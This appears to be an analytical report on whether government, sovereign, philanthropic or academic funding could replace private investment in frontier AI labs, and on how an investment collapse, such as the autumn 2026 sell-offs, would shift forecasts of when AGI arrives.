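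*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. It probably would as long as customers cover most of the company's costs. But the founders can't use their votes to make anyone buy new shares or to persuade a supplier to wait for its rent. The arrangement would therefore help much less at a lab like OpenAI, which needs new money every few months.

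DeepSeek shows that a wealthy, patient owner can fund AI development without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng made a fortune from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade shares, and founded DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and it paid for DeepSeek's early models without venture capital. Liang could publish the lab's methods, give its models away and charge customers very little because no outside investor expected a return.

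High-Flyer managed roughly $8 billion. A fund of that size that earned 20% in a year and charged common hedge-fund fees (2% of assets and 20% of profits) would collect about $480 million in fees. That would cover all the compute behind DeepSeek-V3 several times over, using the earlier estimate of $25 million to $60 million, but less than five days of Anthropic's compute bill.

### What the US government pays for

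American civilian agencies spend little on AI compared with frontier labs. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's AI budget at $889 million for fiscal year 2026 and requests $1.97 billion for 2027. Both totals include commercial AI tools bought for the department's staff.

Nearly all the increase is for computers. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for a new office, mostly to buy and run supercomputers. The office would oversee the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by giving scientists better AI and computers. Without the new office, the department's AI request would be 13% lower than its 2026 budget.

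The research grants are smaller still. According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the department has awarded $320 million to develop the mission's platform and offered another $294 million to teams working on scientific problems. Most of this comes from its regular budget. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian work on AI for science, and the department says it will use some of the law's money to develop "self-improving AI models". The $150 million would pay for about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute.

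Scientific American reports that the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science but expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the computer science at American universities, received $8.75 billion for 2026, but the White House requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

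Only the Pentagon has requested funding on the scale of a frontier lab's. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion in "sovereign AI infrastructure" funding for large computing centres, many of them government-owned, and small portable ones for troops in the field. Another $2.9 billion would go to classified AI work and projects in areas such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. That request probably overlaps with the $46 billion.

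| US programme | Amount | Status | Would pay Anthropic's compute bill for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, all AI work, 2026 | $0.89 billion | Approved | 8 days |
| Energy Department, all AI work, 2027 | $1.97 billion | Requested | 18 days |
| AI in science | $5 billion | Pledged | 46 days |
| National Science Foundation, all fields, 2026 | $8.75 billion | Approved | 80 days |
| Pentagon, AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Requested | 14 months |

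The Pentagon may never get the $46 billion, because it is part of a $350 billion package that needs a special budget procedure. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, reports that House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defence through this procedure and that the Senate had not voted on a budget plan before the midterm elections. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reports that the Senate's Republican leader was unsure the package would pass.

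The regular budget could still fund some of it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would pay for nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion, about a fifth. That sum includes $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for fighter aircraft, so AI would have to compete with weapons for the rest. AI infrastructure also has little history of funding in the budget. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that one part of the programme received nothing in 2025 or 2026.

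Even if Congress approved the whole plan, the Pentagon would mostly be buying computers to run AI for its own purposes. The plan does include a central site for training models, which could host frontier research. For now, the Pentagon gets frontier models from private labs and can switch suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models, the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

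### China, Europe and the Gulf

China's government probably spends more on AI than any other. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital expenditure on AI would reach $84–98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion coming from the state. That is more than Anthropic's yearly compute bill, but it pays for data centres, chips and power supplies across the country, and no single lab receives most of it. Less money is set aside for AI companies. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about $8 billion to invest over several years.

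The Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public offices, and it wants to depend less on American technology. It would still want both after a collapse in Silicon Valley, and might want the second even more, since China would have a chance to take the lead. But Chinese labs already have trouble getting advanced chips, so extra state funding would speed up their progress less than it would an American lab's.

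In its largest announcement, InvestAI, the European Union promised in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion. Three quarters of that was to come from companies, which might withdraw in a bust. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for a few "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Research receives much less. The European Commission aims to spend more than €3 billion a year on AI through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. That is about $3.5 billion, roughly the cost of a month of Anthropic's compute, and it is divided among universities and companies across Europe.

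The Gulf states have enough money to replace lost investors. Their sovereign wealth funds manage more than $4 trillion, so $40 billion a year would be about 1% of their assets. These states want an industry that will outlast oil, and influence over a technology they expect to be important. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceXAI. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI. Abu Dhabi is also building a very large campus of data centres, with OpenAI as one of the first users.

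But the Gulf funds already invest in the labs and expect a return. If other shareholders decided that AI would never pay, the funds would have lost money on the same shares and might reach the same conclusion. Their political motives make them more likely to stay than an ordinary investment firm, but they mostly buy shares and buildings, and neither guarantees that a lab will spend the money on research.

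### Would a government rescue a failing lab?

No government appears to have publicly offered to support a frontier lab that ran out of money. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five frontier companies and others would replace one that failed. That is a good reason to let a single lab fail, but it wouldn't apply if all of them were in trouble at once.

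In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered taking shares in AI companies. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described Altman's idea that each leading AI company should give 5% of its shares to American sovereign funds. Donating shares would bring the labs no money, but the government would then lose money if the labs' value fell. A 5% stake in Anthropic, for example, is worth $70 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

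The US government has bought into a struggling technology company before. In August 2025, it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised Intel in grants. That amount would have paid for less than three months of Anthropic's compute.

The Pentagon's lending office could provide more money, because a 2025 law lets it lend up to $200 billion to strengthen the industries that defence relies on. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes another $20 billion to cover the expected cost of such loans. A government that wanted to save a lab or its data centres might use a programme like this. But a loan is only useful to a company that can repay it, so it would help a lab facing a credit squeeze more than one that had lost its customers.

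A government bailout of AI companies would face opposition from both the left and the right. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse the industry any help and expect voters to reward them for it. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare their refusal before the companies ask. Kyrylenko (2026), writing from the right in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government shareholdings would concentrate power in Washington. All three are advocacy pieces, and politicians who oppose bailouts in good times sometimes vote for them in a crisis, as they did in 2008 to protect ordinary people's savings and jobs. A research lab could close without endangering either, but a default on its data-centre debts might put them at risk.

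### People who want AGI anyway

People started the leading labs for reasons other than profit. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", when few investors took the idea seriously. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to develop powerful AI more safely, and their first big investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had worried about the dangers of AI for years. If such people built the field before there was money in it, they might also keep it going after private investors withdrew.

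OpenAI's history suggests that donations could not replace private investment. OpenAI says it received about $135 million in donations as a non-profit. In 2017, its leaders concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could hope to raise from donors. They created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. The $135 million would now pay for little more than a day of Anthropic's compute. Several of Anthropic's early backers cared more about AI's dangers than about profit, but its first two funding rounds raised only about $700 million, or 0.5% of what it has raised since its founding.

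Philanthropy has grown much more slowly than the labs' costs. American foundations together gave about $110 billion to all causes in 2024, and a single frontier lab would need more than a third of that.

Some believers in AGI are now extremely rich, but mostly on paper. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owned about a quarter of the company when it restructured in October 2025. That stake would be worth around $300 billion at the valuation OpenAI hopes for. The foundation could hardly use it to rescue OpenAI, because a crisis that made a rescue necessary would also cause the shares to lose most of their value. Anthropic's founders and staff have the same problem. Musk and a few other billionaires own large businesses outside AI and could pay for a lab for some years, if they could find buyers for their shares.

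Staff could also accept lower pay. Anthropic spent about $3.2 billion on research costs other than compute, including salaries, in the first half of 2026. Even if its research staff had worked for nothing, it would have saved at most $6.4 billion a year, less than a sixth of its current compute bill. The researchers' commitment to AGI probably matters more for how a lab spends its remaining money, because someone committed to AGI will spend the last billion dollars on a risky new method rather than on making the existing product cheaper, as an ordinary manager would.

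### Universities, non-profits and open models

Thousands of academic AI researchers would keep their jobs in a bust, and some of their work needs few chips. Academics invented or helped invent several methods that the labs now use, including a much faster way to compute attention, the transformer's central operation, developed at Stanford in 2022. They can also study how existing models work and test them for dangerous behaviour.

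Academic researchers' cheapest successes often depend on somebody else's expensive model. In early 2025, a team led from Stanford trained a reasoning model called s1 in 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $20 at ordinary rental prices. But the team started from a model that Alibaba had already paid to train, and taught it with 1,000 examples of reasoning written by a Google model. The experiment showed that a small amount of good data can teach a capable model to reason for longer, but the $20 does not include the cost of creating that capable model.

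Public institutions can train a large model from scratch, but they remain years behind the frontier. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier.

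In the US, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its models together with the training data and code. It received $152 million over five years from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, or about $30 million a year. Anthropic spends about $30 million on compute every seven hours. Nvidia provided about half of the $152 million, and its income would fall if private investors withdrew.

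Public funding for academics was already under pressure. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina says the computer science department has limited its recruitment to three graduate research scholars since 2024. A researcher laid off by a lab might find no university position open.

New public supercomputers could do more. In October 2025, the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago announced one called Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It would have perhaps three quarters of the capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI. A team that had Solstice to itself for several months could train a very large model. But Argonne planned it as a partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, so its construction depends partly on private money.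 Physicists, chemists and many others will also want to use it.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, so a loss of commercial funding would also hurt open-weight development. Anyone could still use the models these companies had already released, and universities could improve and combine them for years, much as s1's developers did. But somebody would have to pay for another large training run to make a better base model.

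### How much of a loss could public money replace?

If the five leading American labs halved their research spending, the cut would be about $75 billion a year. Anthropic's research was costing about $35 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, if it took the same 57% of operating costs as in the first half, excluding non-cash charges for donations. If OpenAI divides its costs the same way, its research cost a little over $50 billion a year. The other three labs publish no comparable figures, so $20 billion each is a guess. The total is about $150 billion a year.

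The table compares this loss with the public programmes. The first sum adds the Energy Department's 2026 AI budget, about $700 million of AI grants from the National Science Foundation, and all of Europe's research target. The last column uses the earlier formula for a permanent cut, assuming that research compute falls and recovers in line with spending.

| Public money that replaces private research | Amount per year | Share of the loss | Progress becomes slower by a factor of |
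|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 1.7 |
| American and European research budgets | about $5 billion | 7% | 1.6 |
| The same with the American requests for 2027, and the Pentagon's $46 billion spread over three years | about $22 billion | 29% | 1.4 |
| The same, but with the Pentagon's $46 billion spent in one year | about $52 billion | 70% | 1.1 |

The second row is closest to what governments could do with existing programmes, but even that overstates it, because most of this money already pays for other projects. The last two rows count military data centres as research labs. If the Pentagon received its $46 billion, spent it over three years and gave frontier research a tenth of the resulting capacity, public money would replace about 10% of the loss.

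China's state spending would nominally add much more, but it goes mainly to buildings and equipment that American researchers could not use. Gulf money is left out because it is investment that might disappear along with the rest. If a glut made compute cheap, each dollar of public money would replace more compute.

Governments could afford to do far more. NASA's peak share of federal spending would be worth about $280 billion a year today, nearly four times the loss in this example. A Chinese lead might persuade Congress to spend on that scale, as the Soviet Union's early successes in space did in the 1960s. But Congress would probably not act quickly. The Pentagon published its $46 billion request in April 2026, and Congress had still not approved it by mid-November. At its recent rate of growth, Anthropic's spending on compute more than doubles in seven months.

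## How should a fall in investment change a forecast of when AGI arrives?

If private investors stopped funding AI labs and Congress took a year or two to replace the money, a forecaster who expected AGI in 2033 would have two reasons to choose a later date. Labs would have fewer chips and researchers, so they would take longer to make progress. Investors might also have stopped because they had learned that AI was less promising than they thought.

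Investment can fall even while models keep improving. If investors leave because interest rates have risen, the forecaster should allow only for the chips that firms no longer buy. If models stop improving and investors leave, the forecaster should also treat the lack of progress as evidence that AGI is further away.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is either three or nine years away and considers both equally likely, so the average is six. A crash caused by disappointing models is, say, twice as likely if AGI is nine years away as if it is three. After such a crash, the forecaster should consider nine years twice as likely as three, which raises the average to seven. A crash caused by interest rates is equally likely in both cases, so the average stays at six. After either crash, the forecaster must also add the delay caused by the lost funding.

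A forecaster who has already moved the date later because of poor test results shouldn't move it again when share prices fall in response, because that would count the same news twice. A forecast that already allows for a possible crash should move slightly earlier with each year that passes without one.

Share prices may also reveal little about AGI because investors are mostly betting on ordinary products. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a blog post from the spring of 2025, argues this from the valuations of the time. OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, $32 billion. Nobody had a good reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely as Anthropic to reach AGI, but it did have far more consumers. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in value while running a much healthier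 business, which fits the post's argument. If the post is right, a fall in AI share prices is mainly evidence about how well those products will sell.

### What set off the sell-offs of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6, 2026. On December 1 they were still about 34% below it despite a partial recovery, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). The S&P 500 had fallen more than 11% from its record and then regained about half of the loss. Reporters attributed the worst days to different causes.

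| Date | Fall that day | Reported cause | News about AI's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | S&P 500, 4.4% | Election results that made pauses in data-centre construction more likely | Almost none |
| November 16 | S&P 500, 1.9%; Nasdaq, 2.5% | High bond yields, chip restrictions on China, doubts about demand for AI | Some |
| November 25 | Nasdaq 100, more than 4% | A continuing retreat from AI shares | Unclear |
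| December 4 | Nasdaq, 2.4%; Nvidia, 7.8% | OpenAI's revenue below target, pressure on Nvidia | Some, mostly about sales |

The November 5 fall in AI stocks followed Democratic victories across the country, according to CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). A forecaster should take the possibility of a pause in building data centres seriously because it would reduce compute, but voters' dislike of data centres is not evidence about whether AI models can improve.

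Bond yields are a similar case. International Business Times' *Wall Street's AI Rally Faces New Test as Tech Stocks Tumble* (2026) lists them among the causes of the November 16 fall. When yields rise, borrowing for data centres costs more and safe bonds become more attractive than risky shares. Yields can rise on good news, as they did on December 1 when American economic reports were stronger than expected. A shortage of chips, for example after a conflict over Taiwan, would also hurt both AI shares and AI research, but it wouldn't be evidence of how promising the research was.

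By late November, a sell-off that had begun for several reasons was causing further selling. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) describes a slide that had already lasted weeks. When prices fall, some investors sell simply because others are selling, which makes the fall even less informative about when AGI will arrive.

The December 4 fall is the most informative of the four. AI shares wiped out the market's gain for the week, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. That was still about 25% above its third-quarter rate, so sales were growing, but by less than OpenAI had planned.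 The shortfall is bad news for a company that needs money from investors every few months, but it is only weak evidence that AGI is further away.

Debt makes investment more likely to crash for reasons that have little to do with AI itself. The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October that AI's value is real but that the boom depends on hidden debt, on companies financing their own customers and on government deficits. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the essay, Sharma expects a rise in long-term interest rates to end the boom and a few surviving companies to keep improving the technology. *AI: A doomsday scenario lurking in the future* (Som, 2026) reports that new debt paid for about 9% of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in the 2024 fiscal year and about 32% by mid-2026. The more the industry borrows, the more a change in interest rates can damage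 research, and the less we can learn about AI from the resulting crash.

### How likely is a collapse?

Forecasters have given probabilities from 5% to 90%, but for different events.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, March 2023 | Annual global AI investment falls by at least half by 2030 | 5% | Investment still rising |
| Remmelt, October 2024 to February 2025 | AI investment and shares fall sharply for at least three months, within five years | 80%, then 90%, 80% and 40% | Shares down, investment still rising |
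| Bet between Marcus and Remmelt, 2025 | AI market crash by the end of 2026 | about 17% | Undecided |
| Manifold, April 2026 | AI bubble bursts before 2028 | 39% | Undecided |
| Polymarket, October 2026 | AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | 6% | Undecided |

Erich Grunewald, who researches AI governance, based the 5% on a comparison with the two AI winters. Grunewald thought both had happened mainly because AI failed to produce impressive results, whereas language models were already useful enough to make money. That view has held up well so far. According to Som, the four largest cloud companies planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before.

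Because spending has grown so fast, it could fall enough to meet Grunewald's definition of an AI winter and still be near its 2025 level. If those four companies halved their spending from the 2026 level, they would spend about $360 billion a year, only slightly less than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025, which nobody considered an AI winter. The damage would come from the end of growth and from commitments companies made expecting it to continue. The labs would still have far more compute than when Grunewald made the forecast.

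Remmelt, who campaigns against AI development, changed his estimate three times in about four months, as *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* records. The last change, from 80% to 40%, came after he decided he had underestimated the influence of tech leaders. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he expects a crash by 2029 because companies are spending too much on data centres for products that are becoming commodities. Marcus, on the other side of the bet, expects customers to keep paying for products that gradually improve. The bet's terms include revenue thresholds, and revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing fast in the autumn of 2026.

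Prediction markets, where people buy and sell bets on future events, gave little warning of the autumn's falls. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported that figure on October 10, four days after Nvidia's peak. Manifold's longer-term market, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, counts the bubble as popped only if at least three major news outlets describe a lasting downturn as the bursting of an AI bubble. A 30% fall at three leading AI companies would count as lasting after three months. Nvidia's fall was large enough by December 1 but far too recent. The market is also small and uses play money, so its 39% chance of a pop deserves only modest weight.

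A bubble in share prices can burst without research collapsing. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) describes work by economists at London Business School and Cambridge who looked for signs of speculation in 170 years of financial journalism. They put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%, though other methods gave different figures. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show when prices will fall or whether labs will then cut their research. None of the published forecasts directly covers a long fall in spending on frontier research, the event that matters most for AGI.

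### Why some forecasts bunch in the next few years

Some forecasters think AGI is quite likely to arrive by about 2030, but that it may take decades if it doesn't arrive by then. This follows from limits on how fast spending can grow.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more on each one. If costs kept rising at the same rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible, but thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI is an enormous commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. On these figures, compute grows 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

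Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. Suppose a forecaster adds 20 percentage points to the probability of AGI for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years, so the probability rises by 11 points a year. At 1.4-fold a year, it takes 6.8 years, and the probability rises by 3 points a year. The table starts at the beginning of 2027 and shows how much the forecast depends on when spending stops growing.

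| Fast growth in spending ends | Probability of AGI by the end of 2030 | Year in which the probability reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12% | 2044 |
| End of 2028 | 28% | 2038 |
| End of 2030 | 44% | 2033 |
| Never | 44% | 2031 |

The forecaster has the same beliefs about the technology in every row. Better algorithms would make all the dates earlier, and they would be later if spending fell instead of just ceasing to grow.

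A commenter on Nesov's article expects a smaller slowdown because chip factories would continue to expand and chipmakers would have to accept lower profits. Compute might then still grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov replies that removing those profits would save less than 3 of the 22 years after 2028, because chipmakers can give them up only once.

Events since 2025 have weakened part of Nesov's case. The commercial success that Nesov doubted has partly arrived, with Anthropic earning $17 billion in a single quarter. With five companies spending $828 billion on infrastructure in a year, a $140 billion training system looks affordable, although a $770 billion one would still take nearly all of that. Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning could do much more than bring out abilities a model already had, but METR has since credited it with much of the faster growth in time horizons. The arithmetic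 of what follows if spending stops growing is unchanged, but fast growth may end later than 2029, and AI may be closer to AGI when it does.

### From no effect to a couple of years

Todd suggested in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might move forecasts of transformative AI a couple of years later. Such falls are common. Nvidia's shares lost about 60% in 2022, and Todd calculated from option prices that the shares had about a 15% chance of losing more than half their value in any year.

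The 2022 fall did no obvious harm to AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following spring. But AI was then a much smaller part of Nvidia's business, and Microsoft alone could pay most of OpenAI's bills. In later replies to a reader, Todd notes that shares can crash without investment falling much, because the big cloud companies earn steady money from other products. Todd found this more plausible in 2024, when less of the spending depended on debt. Todd also thinks a cut in investment might take a couple of years to have an effect.

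Another commenter on Nesov's article similarly guesses, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous speed. This is partly because companies that stop expanding can learn to use what they have more efficiently. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, with compute frozen and *β* equal to 1, the same slowdown takes only about ten months. If the commenter is right, a bust that lasted a year would have little noticeable effect on algorithmic progress.

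*Finance and AI Timelines* expects a falling market to harm AGI research in a different way, because investors would demand profits and labs would move people from research to products like customer-service chatbots. The post predicted that this would happen within 12 to 18 months, but it didn't, and Anthropic was still using most of its compute for research in 2026. However, until that autumn the labs had not faced the long market fall that was supposed to cause this shift. The harm would also be smaller if the best-selling products were useful for research, as coding agents are.

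One commenter on the post argues that a crash would hardly matter, because a world that already has models as good as OpenAI's o3 is "only a few more steps away from superintelligence". Google could carry on alone, and richer companies could take over the start-ups. *What happens if we have another AI winter* also asks whether a winter would slow AGI much. AI has improved a lot since o3, but spending has also grown enormously, so this progress cannot show how the remaining steps would go without that money.

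The disagreement depends mostly on whether AI can improve itself without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded in late November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself for a long time with a fixed amount of compute. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

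Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over AI research completely in 2027. If it does, and a software-only singularity follows, a crash in investment in 2028 would come too late to matter. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which leaves many years in which labs could run out of money. His earlier forecast was much later. In April 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, though full automation and AGI may not mean quite the same thing here. Patel's view is closer to Kokotajlo's, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he expects superintelligence by 2030.

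### A worked forecast

The following example starts at the beginning of 2027. All its inputs are illustrative.

- AGI is six years away at the present pace of progress, so without a collapse it arrives at the start of 2033. This is between Patel's date and Erdil's.
- There is a 20% chance of a funding collapse.
- In a collapse, research spending halves and stays flat for four years. Then it grows as before.
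- Research slows only a year after the collapse begins, because labs still have contracts and chips on order, and the slowdown also lasts four years.
- During the slowdown, progress is three times slower.

The threefold slowdown is a compromise between the earlier estimates for flat spending, 1.6 and 3.4 times. Halving research compute as well would raise the higher estimate to about 6 times, but progress would not slow that much immediately.

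If the collapse begins at the start of 2028, labs make two years of normal progress before research slows at the start of 2029, when AGI is still four years of normal progress away. Over the next four calendar years, labs make only 1.3 years' worth of that progress, so 2.7 years' worth remain when normal growth resumes in 2033. AGI then arrives in the second half of 2035, about 2.7 years later than it would have without the collapse.

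If the collapse begins in the middle of 2031, research slows in the middle of 2032, with half a year's progress left. That progress takes a year and a half at the slower pace, so AGI arrives one year later than forecast. A collapse in 2032 would cause no delay.

More generally, let *R* be the progress still needed when research slows, in years at the normal pace. Let *S* be the slowdown and *L* its length in years. The delay is the smaller of

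*R* × (*S* − 1) and *L* × (1 − 1/*S*)

The left-hand expression applies if AGI arrives during the slowdown, and the right-hand one if funding recovers first. The table shows the early collapse with one input changed at a time. The last column is the delay multiplied by the probability of a collapse.

| Input changed | Range | Delay if the collapse happens | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.7 years | 6 months |
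| Probability of collapse | 5% to 40% | 2.7 years | 2 to 13 months |
| Slowdown | 1.6 to 6 times | 1.5 to 3.3 years | 4 to 8 months |
| Length of the slowdown | 1 to 10 years | 0.7 to 6.7 years | 2 to 16 months |
| Distance to AGI | 2 to 13 years | 0 to 2.7 years | 0 to 6 months |

The length of the slowdown matters most to the forecast, and before a collapse in investment, the probability of one matters almost as much. The amount by which progress slows is less important, though researchers have studied it far more closely. Even a complete four-year stop would delay AGI by at most four years, as long as labs then returned to their old pace. The delay would be shorter if they caught up on some of the lost work.

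A forecaster who accepts these inputs should push the date back by about six months now, to account for the chance of an early collapse. If the collapse happens, the forecaster should add a little over two more years, which is close to Todd's estimate. If investment collapsed because models had stopped improving, that would also be evidence that AGI is further away, and would add roughly another year in the earlier example where AGI is three or nine years away. A collapse caused by interest rates would not add that extra year.

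A permanent fall in investment delays AGI much longer if AGI was far away, whereas the delay from a temporary collapse hardly depends on the distance once AGI is more than a few years away. Suppose progress becomes three times slower at the start of 2029 and stays that way. A forecaster who had expected AGI at the start of 2030 should then expect it in 2032, and one who had expected it at the start of 2040 should expect it in 2062.
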